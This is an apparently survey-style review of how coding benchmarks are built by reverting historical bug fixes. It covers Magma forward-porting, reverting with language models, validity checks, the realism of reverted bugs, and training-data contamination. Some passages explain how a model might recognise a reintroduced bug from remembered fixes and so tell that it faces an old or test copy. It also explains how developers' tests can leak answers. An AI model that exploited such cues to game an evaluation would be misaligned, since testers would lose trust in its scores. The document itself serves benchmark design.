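*In the Magma chamber* (2025) examined how well Magma's approach still works after four years. The researchers chose 32 vulnerabilities from seven projects, each with a public input that triggered the bug in the original vulnerable version but not in the fixed one. They tried to restore each bug in three versions of its project: one close to the version Magma had used, an intermediate one, and the latest, usually from 2024.

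They first had Git apply the old fixes backwards, which did not work directly on the latest version of any project. They then edited the files by hand so that the repaired lines looked as they had before the fix. In libTIFF, a library for TIFF images, one fix had added a condition to stop a loop from writing past the end of a row of pixels. Restoring the bug meant removing that condition again, along with an error check after the loop:

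```c
while (n-- > 0 && npixels < imagewidth && op_offset < scanline)  // repaired
while (n-- > 0 && npixels < imagewidth)                          // vulnerable
```

With this kind of edit, the public inputs triggered 24 of the 32 bugs in the version closest to Magma's, but only 17 in the latest version. Restoring three of the other 15 bugs stopped the project from compiling. For two more, the input could not run because libTIFF no longer included the small command-line tools it was meant for. For the remaining ten, the project compiled and processed the input with no sign of the bug.

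To find out why, the researchers looked for the later commits that had disabled each bug. They sometimes used `git bisect`, which repeatedly halves a range of commits until it finds the one where a result changes. They then undid those commits as well as the fix. This revived nine more bugs, for a total of 26 out of 32, or 81% (the paper gives 76%). They gave up on the other six because the changes had become too numerous or widespread. They generally stopped when a bug required undoing more than four commits besides the fix.

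The researchers sorted the commits that had got in the way into six categories:

| Type of later change | Commits | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| New or better checks and processing of input | 18 | libxml2 began to check where the input ends before reading on |
| Change to a variable's type or structure | 5 | Lua replaced `ci->func` with `ci->func.p` |
| Removed feature | 3 | libTIFF dropped the tool that the input needed |
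| Corrected error handling | 3 | libxml2 began to protect its record of having reached the end of a file |
| Refactoring | 3 | libTIFF split a block of code among several functions |
| Renamed variable | 1 | libTIFF added `_p` to the end of a name |

A renamed variable is easy to deal with because the project will not compile until the builder corrects the name. New input checks are more common and harder to notice. The faulty lines are back in place and the program works, but the checks stop the dangerous input from reaching them.

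Something similar happened with a bug in `tiffcp`, libTIFF's tool for copying images. The tool chooses between several copying functions according to how an image stores its data. A later commit changed how it made this choice, so the input that used to trigger the bug went to a different function and no longer ran the faulty code, which was still in the source.

The researchers acknowledge that they tried only one known input per bug. A modified input might have worked where that one failed, so more than 17 of the bugs could be live. But they had picked bugs with working public inputs, which may be easier to restore than most. *Investigating the Effectiveness of Forward-Porting Bugs*, a thesis covering three open-source libraries, reports a far lower success rate. Of the 22 vulnerabilities restored in the latest versions, its experiment triggered one and reached two.

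### Side effects and effort

Each commit a builder undoes takes the project further from its real current state. One of the restored Lua bugs left every test in the project's suite passing, but another broke most of them. The second also conflicted with a third Lua bug, so the same copy of Lua could not contain both. Restoring the two libpng bugs, including the division by zero described above, made 7 of the library's 32 tests fail.

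The builder wants some tests to fail, because they test for the restored bug. *In the Magma chamber* suggests deciding test by test which failures are acceptable. It also proposes dropping a bug if it takes too many changes to restore, conflicts with other bugs, or damages the program's normal functions.

The manual work took more than a year. Finding one commit that had disabled a bug took up to a week of close analysis. `git bisect` was much faster, but it identifies a whole commit even when only a few of its lines matter. The process also gets slower with every step. For one bug in Poppler, a PDF library, the fourth commit to undo affected 14 files. To find the next one, the researchers would have had to test another 8 to 13 versions and repeat the changes to all 14 files in each.

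### Magma since its release

*The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems with the full collection. By 2021 Magma had grown to 138 bugs in nine programs. When the team moved the programs to recent versions in 2025, 57 of the stored changes no longer applied. They repaired most of these and retired 11 bugs, leaving 127.

In new 24-hour tests, three fuzzers together reached 77 of the 127 bugs and triggered 43. They reached 91% of the bugs that the team had to port again but triggered only 34%, so most of the repaired changes are in code that still runs. The tests don't show whether the untriggered bugs are hard to trigger or can no longer occur.

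Hazimeh and colleagues also added tools that automate part of the updating, as well as a way to collect inputs that trigger each bug. The public catalogues had listed 246 new vulnerabilities in Magma's programs since 2021, so maintainers who retire bugs that no longer work should have plenty of candidates to replace them.

### Reverting with a language model

Yang and colleagues also first tried to reverse old changes with Git, but this failed for the large majority. They then looked at 100 pull requests from sqlfluff, a tool that checks database queries. Most of the changes were still in the current code, but other edits had moved them to different lines or files. Git relies on the position and exact wording of the surrounding lines, but a language model can recognise the same change elsewhere.

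Yang and colleagues use pull requests mostly from 2023 onwards. They skip any that changed more than eight files, because no agent at the time had solved a SWE-bench task that required editing more than six. For each file that a pull request changed, a model receives the old diff and the file's current contents, and rewrites the whole file with the change undone. They combine these edits into one patch, apply it and run the existing tests. They keep the patch if at least one test that used to pass now fails.

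Of the candidates, 33.8% broke a test, which gave 2,344 tasks. The rest broke none, either because no test covered the code or because undoing the change did not cause a problem. Each candidate cost 5.53 cents on average, or about 16 cents per task produced.

To check the method, Yang and colleagues tried to recreate 100 Django tasks from SWE-bench in a single recent version of Django. They succeeded with 92. In 84 of these, exactly the same tests failed as in the original task. In the other eight, only some of those tests failed, because developers had since removed the rest. The success rate is much higher than 33.8% partly because every SWE-bench task already comes with a test that detects the change.

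The method accepts more pull requests than SWE-bench does. It doesn't need a linked issue, because a model can write the task description, and it doesn't need the pull request to include tests, because the project's current tests may already cover the change. It also doesn't try to separate bug fixes from new features, and a test will fail if a feature is removed, just as it would if a bug were restored.

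If the builder uses the original bug report as the task description, parts of it may be out of date, such as line numbers that have shifted or descriptions of behaviour that has since changed. Yang and colleagues suggest choosing a version of the project closer to the date of the report, which gives up some of the advantage of using current code.

Models can also learn from reversed fixes how to write similar bugs in unrelated code, as in *SWE-at-Scale* (2026).

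### Mistakes that the model adds

A model may undo a change only partly. *Skill Issue* (2026), which uses a model to undo old pull requests in current code, describes a common mistake in which the model deletes an import (a line that makes code from another file available) that other parts of the program still need. The project then fails to compile, so the tests fail and an automatic check reports that the bug is back.

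The other mistake is leaving part of the fix in the code. If the developers fixed the bug by writing a new function and calling it, the model may delete the call but leave the function. The agent then finds the function, often under a name that describes its purpose, and only has to call it again.

Testing alone does not catch either mistake. The researchers added a check that examines the code without running it, and applied it to 280 tasks from the koog project. It rejected 56 of them, or one in five. Of those, 36 had a missing import and 26 had a leftover fix, including six with both. The usual test, which confirms that reversing the fix makes something fail, had already passed 36 of the 56 rejected tasks.

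### Searching the history for fixes

Wei and colleagues' Self-play SWE-RL trains one model both to damage projects and to repair them, and lets the model choose which changes to undo. In the version of the instructions that uses a project's history, the model searches the log for commit messages with words such as "fix", "bug" or "crash". It can restore an entire file to an earlier state, undo selected lines, or combine reversals from several commits. It then makes any small corrections the project needs to run, such as updating a function's name.

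The result is not always a bug the project once had. The instructions also allow the model to undo optimizations and other improvements, and combining several commits can produce a program that never existed. Minor corrections can also change how the restored code behaves.

Along with the bug, the model has to supply a script that runs the relevant tests and a program that reads the results. It also deletes or weakens some of the tests that would reveal the bug. During repair, these test changes are shown in reverse as a description of what the code should do. Wei and colleagues delete the project's history and start a new one before the repair begins, so that the answer can't be recovered from it.

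### Validity checks in Self-play SWE-RL

An automatic system checks each bug before the model tries to repair it:

- The listed test files must exist in the original project and include every test file that the model weakened.
- The program that reads the test results must correctly report which tests passed and which failed.
- On the original code, the tests must run and at least a set number must pass.
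- The bug must involve a minimum number of changed files.
- At least a set number of tests that passed before must now fail.
- Some of the failing tests must pass once the model has weakened them.
- Every changed file must contribute to the bug.

Wei and colleagues call the last check inverse mutation testing. Ordinary mutation testing makes small random changes to a program to see whether its tests detect them. Inverse mutation testing starts from the damaged project, restores one of the changed files to its correct version, and runs the original tests. If at least one failing test now passes, that file contributed to the bug. The system then damages the file again and moves on to the next. It rejects the bug if any of the changed files did not contribute.

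This check prevents the model from making pointless edits to reach the minimum number of files, but it is less precise than minimizing a fix. A file passes even if only one of its ten changed lines matters. The check can also reject a genuine bug. Suppose a fix added a setting to a function in one file and made another file use it. If the tests pass only when both parts are present, they still fail when either file is restored alone, so the system rejects the bug.

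None of the checks compares the damage with the project's real history, so a model that ignores the log and invents its own bug can pass all of them. The reward does not measure authenticity either. It is highest for bugs that the model repairs in only a few of its attempts. A builder who borrows this method to recover real bugs would need to compare each result with the original fix.

### Reverted changes as training material

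Wei and colleagues got their best repair agent from a mixture of code removal and reverted changes. This does not show how much reverting contributed, since having two kinds of task instead of one might have helped by itself. They describe the differences between their methods as subtle, and estimate the typical error in such comparisons at about 2% on SWE-bench Verified.

Their main results are gains of 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro. These gains come from the whole training process, which also included learning to create bugs and making new tasks out of failed repairs, so they don't show how much reverting old fixes helped on its own.

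Yang and colleagues did test reverted changes separately. They made 1,000 tasks with each of four methods, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt them, and trained a much smaller model on the same number of successful attempts from each method. They then measured how many SWE-bench Verified tasks the smaller model could solve:

| How the tasks were made | Median lines changed | Tasks solved after training |
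|---|---:|---:|
| A model undid a pull request | 14 | 9.2% (± 1.7) |
| A model rewrote a function from its description | 24 | 8.8% (± 1.7) |
| Fixed rules altered the code | 5 | 8.6% (± 1.8) |
| A model deliberately introduced a bug | 3 | 5.7% (± 1.5) |

Undoing pull requests came first, but its lead over the next two methods is well within the margin of error. Yang and colleagues had expected it to do best because SWE-bench's tasks come from pull requests. Simple rules produced tasks that were almost as useful and cost nothing per bug, so someone who only wants to train a repair agent may not need real bugs. The clearest difference is between these three methods and asking a model to introduce a bug, which also came last in the comparison by Wei and colleagues.

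## How closely reverted bugs resemble the bugs developers face

A reverted bug began as a real developer's mistake, but a task built around it can differ from developers' usual work. Project histories contain only the bugs that someone noticed and fixed, so a collection drawn from them may have too many of some kinds. A bug's tests and descriptions may also date from after the fix, when the developers already knew what was wrong. "Realistic" can therefore refer to the faulty code, the selection of bugs or the material that comes with them.

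### Real bugs compared with mutants

Researchers have long asked whether mutants, small faults that a tool makes by rule, can replace real bugs. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) concluded that mutants resemble real faults, and that faults planted by hand seem harder to detect than real ones. But only one of their eight programs, a C program of 5,905 lines, had real faults, 38 in total.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, made the comparison on a much larger scale, using the 357 bugs then in Defects4J and 230,000 mutants of the same five Java programs. Their tool made the mutants by replacing constants and operators, altering conditions and deleting statements. For each real bug, they ran the developers' tests with and without a test that exposes it. If adding that test also exposed a mutant that the other tests had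 missed, they called the mutant "coupled" to the bug.

By this measure, 73% of the real bugs had at least one counterpart, though usually few. When the extra test ran no new lines of code, it exposed two additional mutants on average.

Just and colleagues examined the other 95 bugs by hand. New or improved rules could imitate 32 of them, for example by swapping two arguments of the same type. For the remaining 63, about one bug in six, they found no suitable rule. In 37 of these, the algorithm was wrong and the developers had to change or rewrite it. Others look trivial, such as this one from Commons Lang, a library of Java utilities:

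```diff
- lookupMap = new HashMap<CharSequence, CharSequence>();
+ lookupMap = new HashMap<String, CharSequence>();
```

The program uses this table to look up text. Java has several classes of text object, and two objects of different classes may not count as equal even if they contain the same characters, so the library could fail to find an existing entry. The buggy and fixed versions of the line differ by a single word, but a rule that produced this mistake would have to account for how Java compares text.

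Another experiment used 35,141 automatically generated test suites. Suites that exposed more mutants were more likely to expose the real bug, even when the suites ran the same code. Mutants are therefore a reasonable way to rank test suites. But these experiments only compare which tests fail. An agent usually reads the code, where two faults that make the same test fail can look very different.

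*RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested how well twelve language models find bugs by reading code that describes computer hardware. They missed 28 of 504 bugs that other models had made while writing the code, but only 9 of 504 mutants in the same designs. A mutant such as a flipped comparison changes one visible symbol, whereas a model's own mistake is in code that the model generated to look right. The benchmark calls the model-written bugs "real", but it doesn't show how often reviewers would miss bugs written by people.

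### Real bugs compared with model-written ones

Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, built BugSourceBench to measure how a bug's origin affects repair. The main version has 127 short Python tasks, each with one set of tests and four faulty programs. For one program, a person made between one and four small edits to a correct solution. For another, a person edited a wrong program that GPT-5 mini had written. The last two are failed attempts at the task by the models Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and gpt-oss-20b. Three stronger models then tried to repair the programs with the help of the test output:

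| Origin of the faulty program | GPT-5.2 | o4-mini | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct solution, edited by a person | 67.7% | 70.9% | 81.1% |
| Wrong model-written program, edited by a person | 53.5% | 56.7% | 51.2% |
| Failed attempt by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 44.9% | 44.9% | 44.9% |
| Failed attempt by gpt-oss-20b | 50.4% | 49.6% | 44.9% |

Claude Sonnet did best on the bugs that people put into correct programs, but it did no better than the other two models on the rest. The smaller Qwen model tended to misuse types and libraries, while gpt-oss-20b more often overlooked unusual cases. When Choi and colleagues compared the edits by numerical similarity, the most similar edits tended to come from the same source.

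The annotators planted the human bugs on request and changed only a few places, so most of the correct solution was still there, while a model's failed attempt may be wrong throughout. This probably explains part of the gap in repair rates. The results show that a score on bugs from one source predicts the score on bugs from another poorly. Because none of these bugs came from a project's history, the results don't show that reverted bugs are easier to fix than model-written ones.

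*SWE-at-Scale* trained two small models on 13,407 reversed fixes and had them create bugs in the same files as tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Three software engineers, each with at least three years of experience, looked at pairs of one generated and one real past bug and chose the one they would be more likely to encounter at work. They picked the generated bug in 55.9% of cases for one model and 61.2% for the other. The best figure for general-purpose models that had to rewrite a function was 51.8%, and models that had to insert a bug did much worse.

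These engineers did not find real bugs more believable than good imitations. Real bugs can be strange, which counts against them when engineers judge what seems typical. The engineers also saw the bug reports, and a model had written those for the generated bugs, so clearer writing may have influenced their choice.

Four models solved 70% to 97% of the real tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but only 17% to 37% of the bugs from the better generator. The real tasks had been public for years, so the models' familiarity with them may account for some of the difference.

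In *BugPilot* (2025), the bugs that agents planted on purpose were less varied than real ones and typically far simpler, while the bugs they caused by accident were the hardest to repair.

### Which bugs leave a record

Reverting fixes can recover only bugs that someone noticed and fixed. Automatic scoring usually also requires a test that exposes the bug. Each requirement can make the mix of recovered bugs differ from the mix developers face.

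For their study of mutants, Just and colleagues began with 1,179 commits that looked like fixes. They could compile the buggy and fixed versions for 836 of these, had a test that reproduced the bug for 437, and could separate the fix from other changes for 357. They acknowledge that searching for issue numbers in commit messages may bias the sample. Earlier research found that some bugs never get an issue, and that a developer's experience affects whether the commit cites one. But it found no relation between the type of bug and whether the fix was linked to an issue, so the search may not favour particular kinds of mistake.

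PROBE, the collection of 2,457 bugs by Paina and colleagues, requires neither an issue nor a test. They collected the bugs in five steps:

1. They took all 13,254 commits that 20 projects received over 18 months. Fixed rules and a language model selected 4,296 that corrected the software's behaviour.
2. A model divided these commits into 4,763 separate bugs, because one commit can fix several.
3. A program traced the repaired lines back to the snapshot of 1 January 2025. It dropped bugs in code that was not there yet, which left 3,345.
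4. An agent with access to the project's history checked whether each bug already existed on that date. This left 2,501.
5. Merging duplicates reduced the total to 2,457.

The projects are JavaScript, TypeScript and Python programs of at most 200,000 lines. The database tool sqlglot and the workflow tool Prefect together supply 38% of the bugs, while three projects supply six or fewer each.

The collection also has errors. Paina and colleagues checked 100 of the bugs by hand and rejected 12. A model reviewed the whole set and rejected 8.5%, in some cases because the bug was newer than the snapshot or the description contradicted the code. Of the 100 bugs checked by hand, the model rejected 17, including only six of the 12 that the human reviewer had rejected. The two agreed little more than they would by chance, so the researchers kept the whole set.

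If the human rejection rate holds for the full collection, about 300 entries are wrong. Even a perfect agent would then appear to miss around 12% of the bugs. Builders can still use the scores to compare agents, but those who study individual misses would first need to check that each bug is real.

### Bugs that maintainers fix and bugs that agents find

Paina and colleagues sorted the maintainers' bugs and the agents' findings into 33 types. These are some of the largest differences:

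| Type of bug | Share of maintainers' fixes | Share of agents' findings |
|---|---:|---:|
| No code for one supported kind of input | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| Wrong type declaration in the public interface | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Degenerate value not handled | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| Wrong regular expression | 1.9% | 4.7% |

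Agents from different companies found similar mixes of bug types. They tended to report mistakes visible in a few lines of code, while maintainers more often fixed gaps in the software's functionality. The Django username bug, a wrong regular expression, is a type that agents reported more than twice as often as maintainers fixed.

The bugs also differ in what it takes to reveal them. Of the maintainers' bugs, 10.8% required a particular environment, compared with 4.7% of the agents' findings. Another 3.8% of the maintainers' bugs required someone to look at the output, compared with 0.7% for agents. Paina and colleagues suggest that people notice failures while using the software, whereas agents mostly inspect the code. Both kinds of bug are hard to turn into automatic tests, so collections that require a fail-to-pass test probably contain even fewer of them.

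A panel of models judged 84% of the agents' unmatched findings to be real bugs. The panel had instructions to demonstrate each bug with input that a user could supply. One researcher graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts and agreed with the panel on 93% of them, excluding those that either side found inconclusive.

The number of bugs still in the code is unknown. Paina and colleagues estimate from the rate of past fixes that maintainers will fix between 7,200 and 9,400 of the snapshot's bugs within ten years. More than two-thirds of the valid bugs that agents report would still be in the code after those ten years. Estimates of how many bugs maintainers would eventually fix range from 13,000 to 748,000, depending on the curve fitted to the data, so they set no useful upper limit.

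Paina and colleagues argue that the fixed bugs reflect maintainers' priorities, because if maintainers had simply run out of time, the unfixed bugs would be of the same types as the fixed ones. But the types could also differ because maintainers never encountered the unfixed bugs. Either way, reverted bugs are a good sample of the problems that people noticed and chose to repair, but a poor basis for estimating how many of a program's bugs an agent can find.

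### Tests written after the fix

A developer who writes a test after fixing a bug knows its cause, but the user who reported the bug often did not. In *Comparing Developer-Provided to User-Provided Tests for Fault Localization and Automated Program Repair*, Just, Parnin and colleagues (2018) took 100 bugs from Defects4J, turned the example in each bug report into an executable test, and compared it with the tests that developers committed with the fix.

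Developers adopted only 20% of the users' tests unchanged. The developers' own tests generally made stricter checks and ran less code unrelated to the bug. For the Commons Lang lookup bug, the user's example used the library's general tool for preparing text for web pages. The developers' test called `LookupTranslator`, the class with the faulty table, directly, so anyone who reads the test knows which file to open. In another case, the developers named their test `testLang857` after the number of the bug report, which an agent with internet access could look up.

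A test can also contain the answer. One bug in Commons Math, a mathematics library, affected a function that multiplies two lists of numbers item by item and adds up the products. The function failed when each list had only one item. The user's test expected the result 1, whereas the developers' test expected `a[0] * b[0]`. An automatic repair tool called ACS produced a different patch for each:

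```java
if (len == 1) {return a[0] * b[0];}  // with the developers' test
if (len == 1) {return 1;}            // with the user's test
```

The tool took the formula from the developers' test and repaired the bug correctly. With the user's test, it produced a patch that passed that test but was wrong for almost any other numbers.

ACS correctly repaired 11 bugs with the developers' tests and five with the users' tests. Another tool, jGenProg, went from one correct repair to none. Just and colleagues also tried six programs that rank lines of code by how likely they are to be faulty. With the users' tests, these programs placed a faulty line near the top 5% to 14% less often.

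The repair results probably exaggerate the effect. The study used only 18 bugs, and at least one tool could already patch each of them with the developers' tests, so changing the tests could do little to improve the results. These tools also relied on tests much more than a language model does. Still, a language model given a failing test that contains `a[0] * b[0]` can copy that expression too.

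An agent gets information the original developer lacked when a builder shows it a failing test, or reverts a fix in a newer version and leaves the later tests in place. SWE-bench prevents this by hiding the fail-to-pass tests. Showing the agent the user's example instead of a test would be closer to what the original developer had.

Older tests can mislead an agent in realistic ways. For seven of the bugs, the existing tests required the faulty behaviour, and the developers had to correct both the tests and the code. A pre-fix snapshot still contains these faulty tests. If a builder replaces them with the corrected versions, the agent no longer has to work out that a passing test is wrong.

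### Bug reports and everyday requests

The original bug report is authentic, but people seldom write to coding agents in that style. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 opening requests from real sessions with the task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Of the real requests, 88% stated only the problem, sometimes with a minor detail such as a link, compared with 7% of the benchmark descriptions. Most of the real requests were also casual, while almost all of the benchmark descriptions were formal.

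The researchers then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to match real requests without changing the code or the tests. Across seven models, the share of solved tasks fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points, with drops of about 9 points for bug fixes and 4 for new features. Stating how the program should behave raised success on bug fixes by 8 points, but including steps for reproducing the bug made no measurable difference. Casual wording had little effect by itself.

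Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because a short request can leave out a detail that the hidden tests require. Real users can also answer questions or correct a misunderstanding later, but Kim and colleagues used only the first message. A builder who wants to imitate everyday use should shorten the report but check that the tests remain fair.

### The code around the bug

A pre-fix snapshot keeps the original code around the bug, but a forward-port or a partial revert, as in the Commons Codec example, may not.

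Sun and colleagues found that similar code nearby can influence what an agent writes. It is therefore worth restoring every copy of a repeated mistake, even if the tests detect only one.

### Which uses need real bugs

The comparisons by Yang and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues suggest that this realism matters least for training a repair agent. Some real examples may still help keep generated bugs from becoming too artificial. Choi and colleagues trained a model to create bugs and repair them, and its success on bugs planted by people first rose and then fell as training continued. Adding 900 reference bugs from all four sources, and rewarding the model for making similar ones, raised its average repair rate from 29.1% to 36.1%. Even 50 reference bugs brought some improvement. *RXSynth* (2026) cites earlier work in which artificial bugs chosen for their similarity to real ones were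 better training material than a larger, unfiltered set.

Real bugs matter more for measuring repair, because models can rank differently depending on where the bugs come from. If the aim is to predict how well an agent will do in everyday use, the request should be realistic too, since fixing a real bug from a long, polished report is a somewhat different skill.

The case for using reverted bugs is strongest in tests of bug finding, because mutants are too easy to spot and bugs that a model plants on purpose tend to be simple. The result should be read as the share of bugs already noticed by people that the agent also found, which is narrower than its ability to find bugs in general.

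In a test of how an agent behaves when it comes across a flaw, the flaw has to matter and look like an ordinary mistake in its surroundings. Where it came from is less important. The engineers' choices in *SWE-at-Scale* suggest that a good imitation can look ordinary to people. A model might still notice something they missed, so a test builder should not rely on human judgement alone.

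## How repositories, bugs and fixes enter a model's training data

A model may detect a reintroduced bug that people overlook, because its training data described the bug or included the code around it. Developers usually train coding models in stages. Pretraining covers trillions of tokens, the words and word fragments that make up a model's input and output. Many developers then add midtraining, a shorter stage with material chosen for a purpose such as software work. Few companies publish their training data, so much of what outsiders know comes from open collections. The best known is The Stack, which *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes as the most influential resource for pretraining code models.

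### Snapshots of code

For *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), Lozhkov, Li and colleagues built the second version of The Stack from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code. They used the archive as it stood on 6 September 2023, took its most recent copy of each GitHub project, and kept only the latest commit on the main branch. They then trained three StarCoder2 models on the collection. Source code made up 775 billion of the 913 billion distinct tokens in the largest model's training data.

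A model trained on a snapshot learns about the project, including its file layout, function names and style. The snapshot also contains every fix that is still in place, but nothing marks these lines as fixes. For example, the pattern in Django's username check ends in `\Z`, and the snapshot doesn't show that it once ended in `$`.

### Pull requests and commits

A pull request shows the code before and after a change and usually explains the reason for it. Lozhkov and colleagues collected about 300 million pull requests and kept 3.3 million after filtering and sampling. Each included its description, the original code, the diffs and the reviewers' comments. To add variety, they kept only about 100 pull requests from any project with more than 1,000, so a particular Django pull request had little chance of being included.

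Newer training recipes use far more of this material. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, describe midtraining at NVIDIA with 12.1 million merged pull requests, which together with their linked issues made up 41% of the mixture. They also made documents that show how a file changed, because a snapshot shows only the final code. Each document gives an early version of the file, then each real commit from oldest to newest, then the final version. A model trained on these documents can learn which new lines replaced which old ones.

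In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned many pull requests into repair exercises. The model received the issue and the relevant files, and learned to produce the developers' patch. SWE-bench sets almost the same task, so testing the model on one of these bugs would repeat an exercise whose answer it had already been trained to produce.

Both teams left out the projects in SWE-bench. This keeps Django out of their training data, but not projects that no well-known benchmark uses, so a builder who avoids famous projects loses the protection of these filters. The filters also cannot remove what a model learned earlier. Yang, Wang and colleagues started from Qwen 2.5, which had already been pretrained.

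### Reports, release notes and advisories

Issue threads describe what went wrong and often how to reproduce it. Some also propose a repair, as Grosse did for Django. Lozhkov and colleagues included 11 billion tokens of GitHub issues in their training data. Django keeps its bug reports on its own website, so Grosse's report would have to reach a model through a general web crawl.

Release notes list what changed between two versions. They usually describe a bug in one sentence and seldom show code. But they frequently refer to specific issues or pull requests, according to *SWE-EVO* (2025), a benchmark that uses release notes as instructions for agents. A model trained on the notes and on those issues or pull requests can connect the description to the fix.

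A security advisory is a public notice about a vulnerability. It typically gives the affected versions, the first safe version and its number in the CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The version numbers matter for forward-porting. If a model has learned that version 3.1 of a library fixed a vulnerability, the same flaw in version 4.0 is unexpected, even if the fix itself was not in the model's training data.

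### Copies and published bug collections

Developers often copy files or whole projects without updating the copies later, so a copy can keep a bug long after the original project fixed it. *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) compared The Stack v2 with the version histories of nearly all public projects and found newer versions of 17.3% of its files. For about 17% of those outdated files, a newer version came from an apparent bug fix. These roughly 17 million files make up 3% of the collection.

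The estimate is rough because Jahanshahi and Mockus identified fixes by words such as "bug" in commit messages, and three of the 20 commits they checked were not clearly fixes. They searched more specifically for known vulnerabilities, by looking for CVE numbers in commit messages. Even in a smaller, cleaned version of The Stack v2, they found 19,944 files with a later version whose commit message cited a CVE number.

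Collections such as Defects4J store the faulty and fixed versions of code together and label them. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) searched the training data of the original StarCoder model for material from 83 software engineering benchmarks. Lozhkov and colleagues removed the answers to several programming benchmarks from StarCoder2's data, but not those to Defects4J or SWE-bench.

It can be hard to tell how a fix entered a model's training data. In *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024) gave codegen-multi, an older model, the start of a repaired function from Defects4J, and the model reproduced the code that followed, including the comments. The function comes from Commons Lang, so the model could have learned it from Defects4J, from the project itself or from one of many copies.

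The routes differ in what they teach:

| Route | Project | Bug | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent code snapshot | Yes | No | Yes, but unlabelled |
| Commit or pull request | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Issue thread | In part | Yes | Sometimes |
| Release notes | In part | Briefly | Seldom as code |
| Security advisory | Little | Yes | Often a version number or link |
| Outdated copy | Yes | Yes, but unlabelled | No |
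| Published bug collection | Little | Yes | Yes |

### Why fixes last longer than bugs in the data

Model developers prefer recent snapshots because a model trained on old code may suggest functions that no longer exist. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *BenchChecker* that a snapshot contains the fix for a bug if the project's developers merged the fix before the snapshot and never removed it. This was the case for most of the bugs in the six collections they examined. The faulty version is in the project's history, which a snapshot leaves out.

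Removing duplicates further favors repaired code. When Lozhkov and colleagues found several nearly identical files, they kept one, preferring projects with more stars and forks (GitHub's counts of bookmarks and copies) and then the latest commit. An outdated copy of a Django file may differ from the official, repaired file by a single line, so the two would normally count as near-duplicates and the official one would be kept.

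Some fixes remain in later code in a different form. Developers of Jackson Databind fixed a security flaw by extending a check on which types of object the library may create, and later moved the check into a separate class. A model trained on the newer code could learn about the protection without having seen the original fix.

### A timeline for the Django bug

The dates for the username bug and StarCoder2 show how the fix could reach a model without any bug collection:

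| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | Django's developers replace the dollar sign with `\Z` |
| April 2023 | Django 4.2 comes out with `\Z` still in place |
| 6 September 2023 | Date of the archive that supplied StarCoder2's source code |
| 14 September 2023 | Date of the Stack Overflow questions and answers in its training data |
| October 2023 | Jimenez and colleagues publish SWE-bench, which includes the bug |

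The fix had been in Django for more than four years by the time of the snapshot. Wu and colleagues found all 12 projects from SWE-bench Verified in The Stack v2. SWE-bench was released too late to be included in the snapshot, but models trained on later snapshots could have learned the fix from both Django and SWE-bench.

A model's training cutoff alone can be misleading. Ramos and colleagues list StarCoder2's cutoff as 2024, but the source code it was trained on dates from September 2023. A builder who relied on the listed year would wrongly assume that the training data included a fix from December 2023.

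### How a remembered fix could expose a revert

Suppose a builder puts the dollar sign back into Django 4.2. The restored line is:

```python
regex = r"^[\w.@+-]+$"
```

No official version of Django had this exact line, because the developers switched to double quotation marks only after the fix. A model that remembers the current file would predict `\Z` here.

The pre-fix snapshot does not have this problem. A model that recognises the bug there could reasonably conclude that it has an old copy of Django.

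### Comparing the probabilities of two lines

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a line is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. To measure whether a model expects the fix, a researcher can compare the two versions of a line:

S = log p(fixed line | context) − log p(buggy line | context)

The context is the code that comes before the line. A score of zero means the model assigns both versions the same probability, and a negative score means it assigns the buggy line a higher one. With natural logarithms, a score of 3 means the fixed line is about 20 times as likely as the buggy one.

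The two Django patterns are identical up to their endings, so the shared part cancels out. Suppose a model gives `\Z` a probability of 0.60 and the dollar sign 0.03. These numbers are invented, as are the others in this example. The score is then

log 0.60 − log 0.03 = −0.51 + 3.51 = 3.00.

Suppose a loop runs one step past the end of a list because someone wrote `range(len(items) + 1)` instead of `range(len(items))`. If the model gives the correct version 0.60 and the faulty one 0.03, the score is again 3.00. But this mistake looks odd in any program, whereas a dollar sign at the end of a pattern is ordinary and would surprise only a model that remembers Django's version. The score measures how much the model prefers one line, so it cannot show whether the model remembers the fix or recognizes an odd-looking mistake.

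A second measurement in an unfamiliar project might separate them:

| Line | Setting | p(fixed) | p(buggy) | S |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Username pattern | Django | 0.60 | 0.03 | 3.00 |
| Username pattern | Unfamiliar project | 0.02 | 0.90 | −3.81 |
| Loop | Familiar project | 0.60 | 0.03 | 3.00 |
| Loop | Unfamiliar project | 0.60 | 0.03 | 3.00 |

Real results would be less clear-cut because the surrounding code also affects the score. If the builder restores the dollar sign only in the second of Django's two username classes, a model can infer from the first that the pattern should end in `\Z`, even if its training data did not include Django.

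A small fix may also barely change the probability a model assigns to the code. One fix in the astronomy library Astropy replaced the number `1` with the variable `right`. Wu and colleagues found that the probability-based measures they tested gave almost the same result for both versions.

### Testing the effect of exposure

*Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) examined whether having seen a bug or its fix changes which one a model prefers. The study used 16,899 bug-fix pairs from ManySStuBs4J, a collection of bugs in open-source Java projects that developers fixed by changing a single statement.

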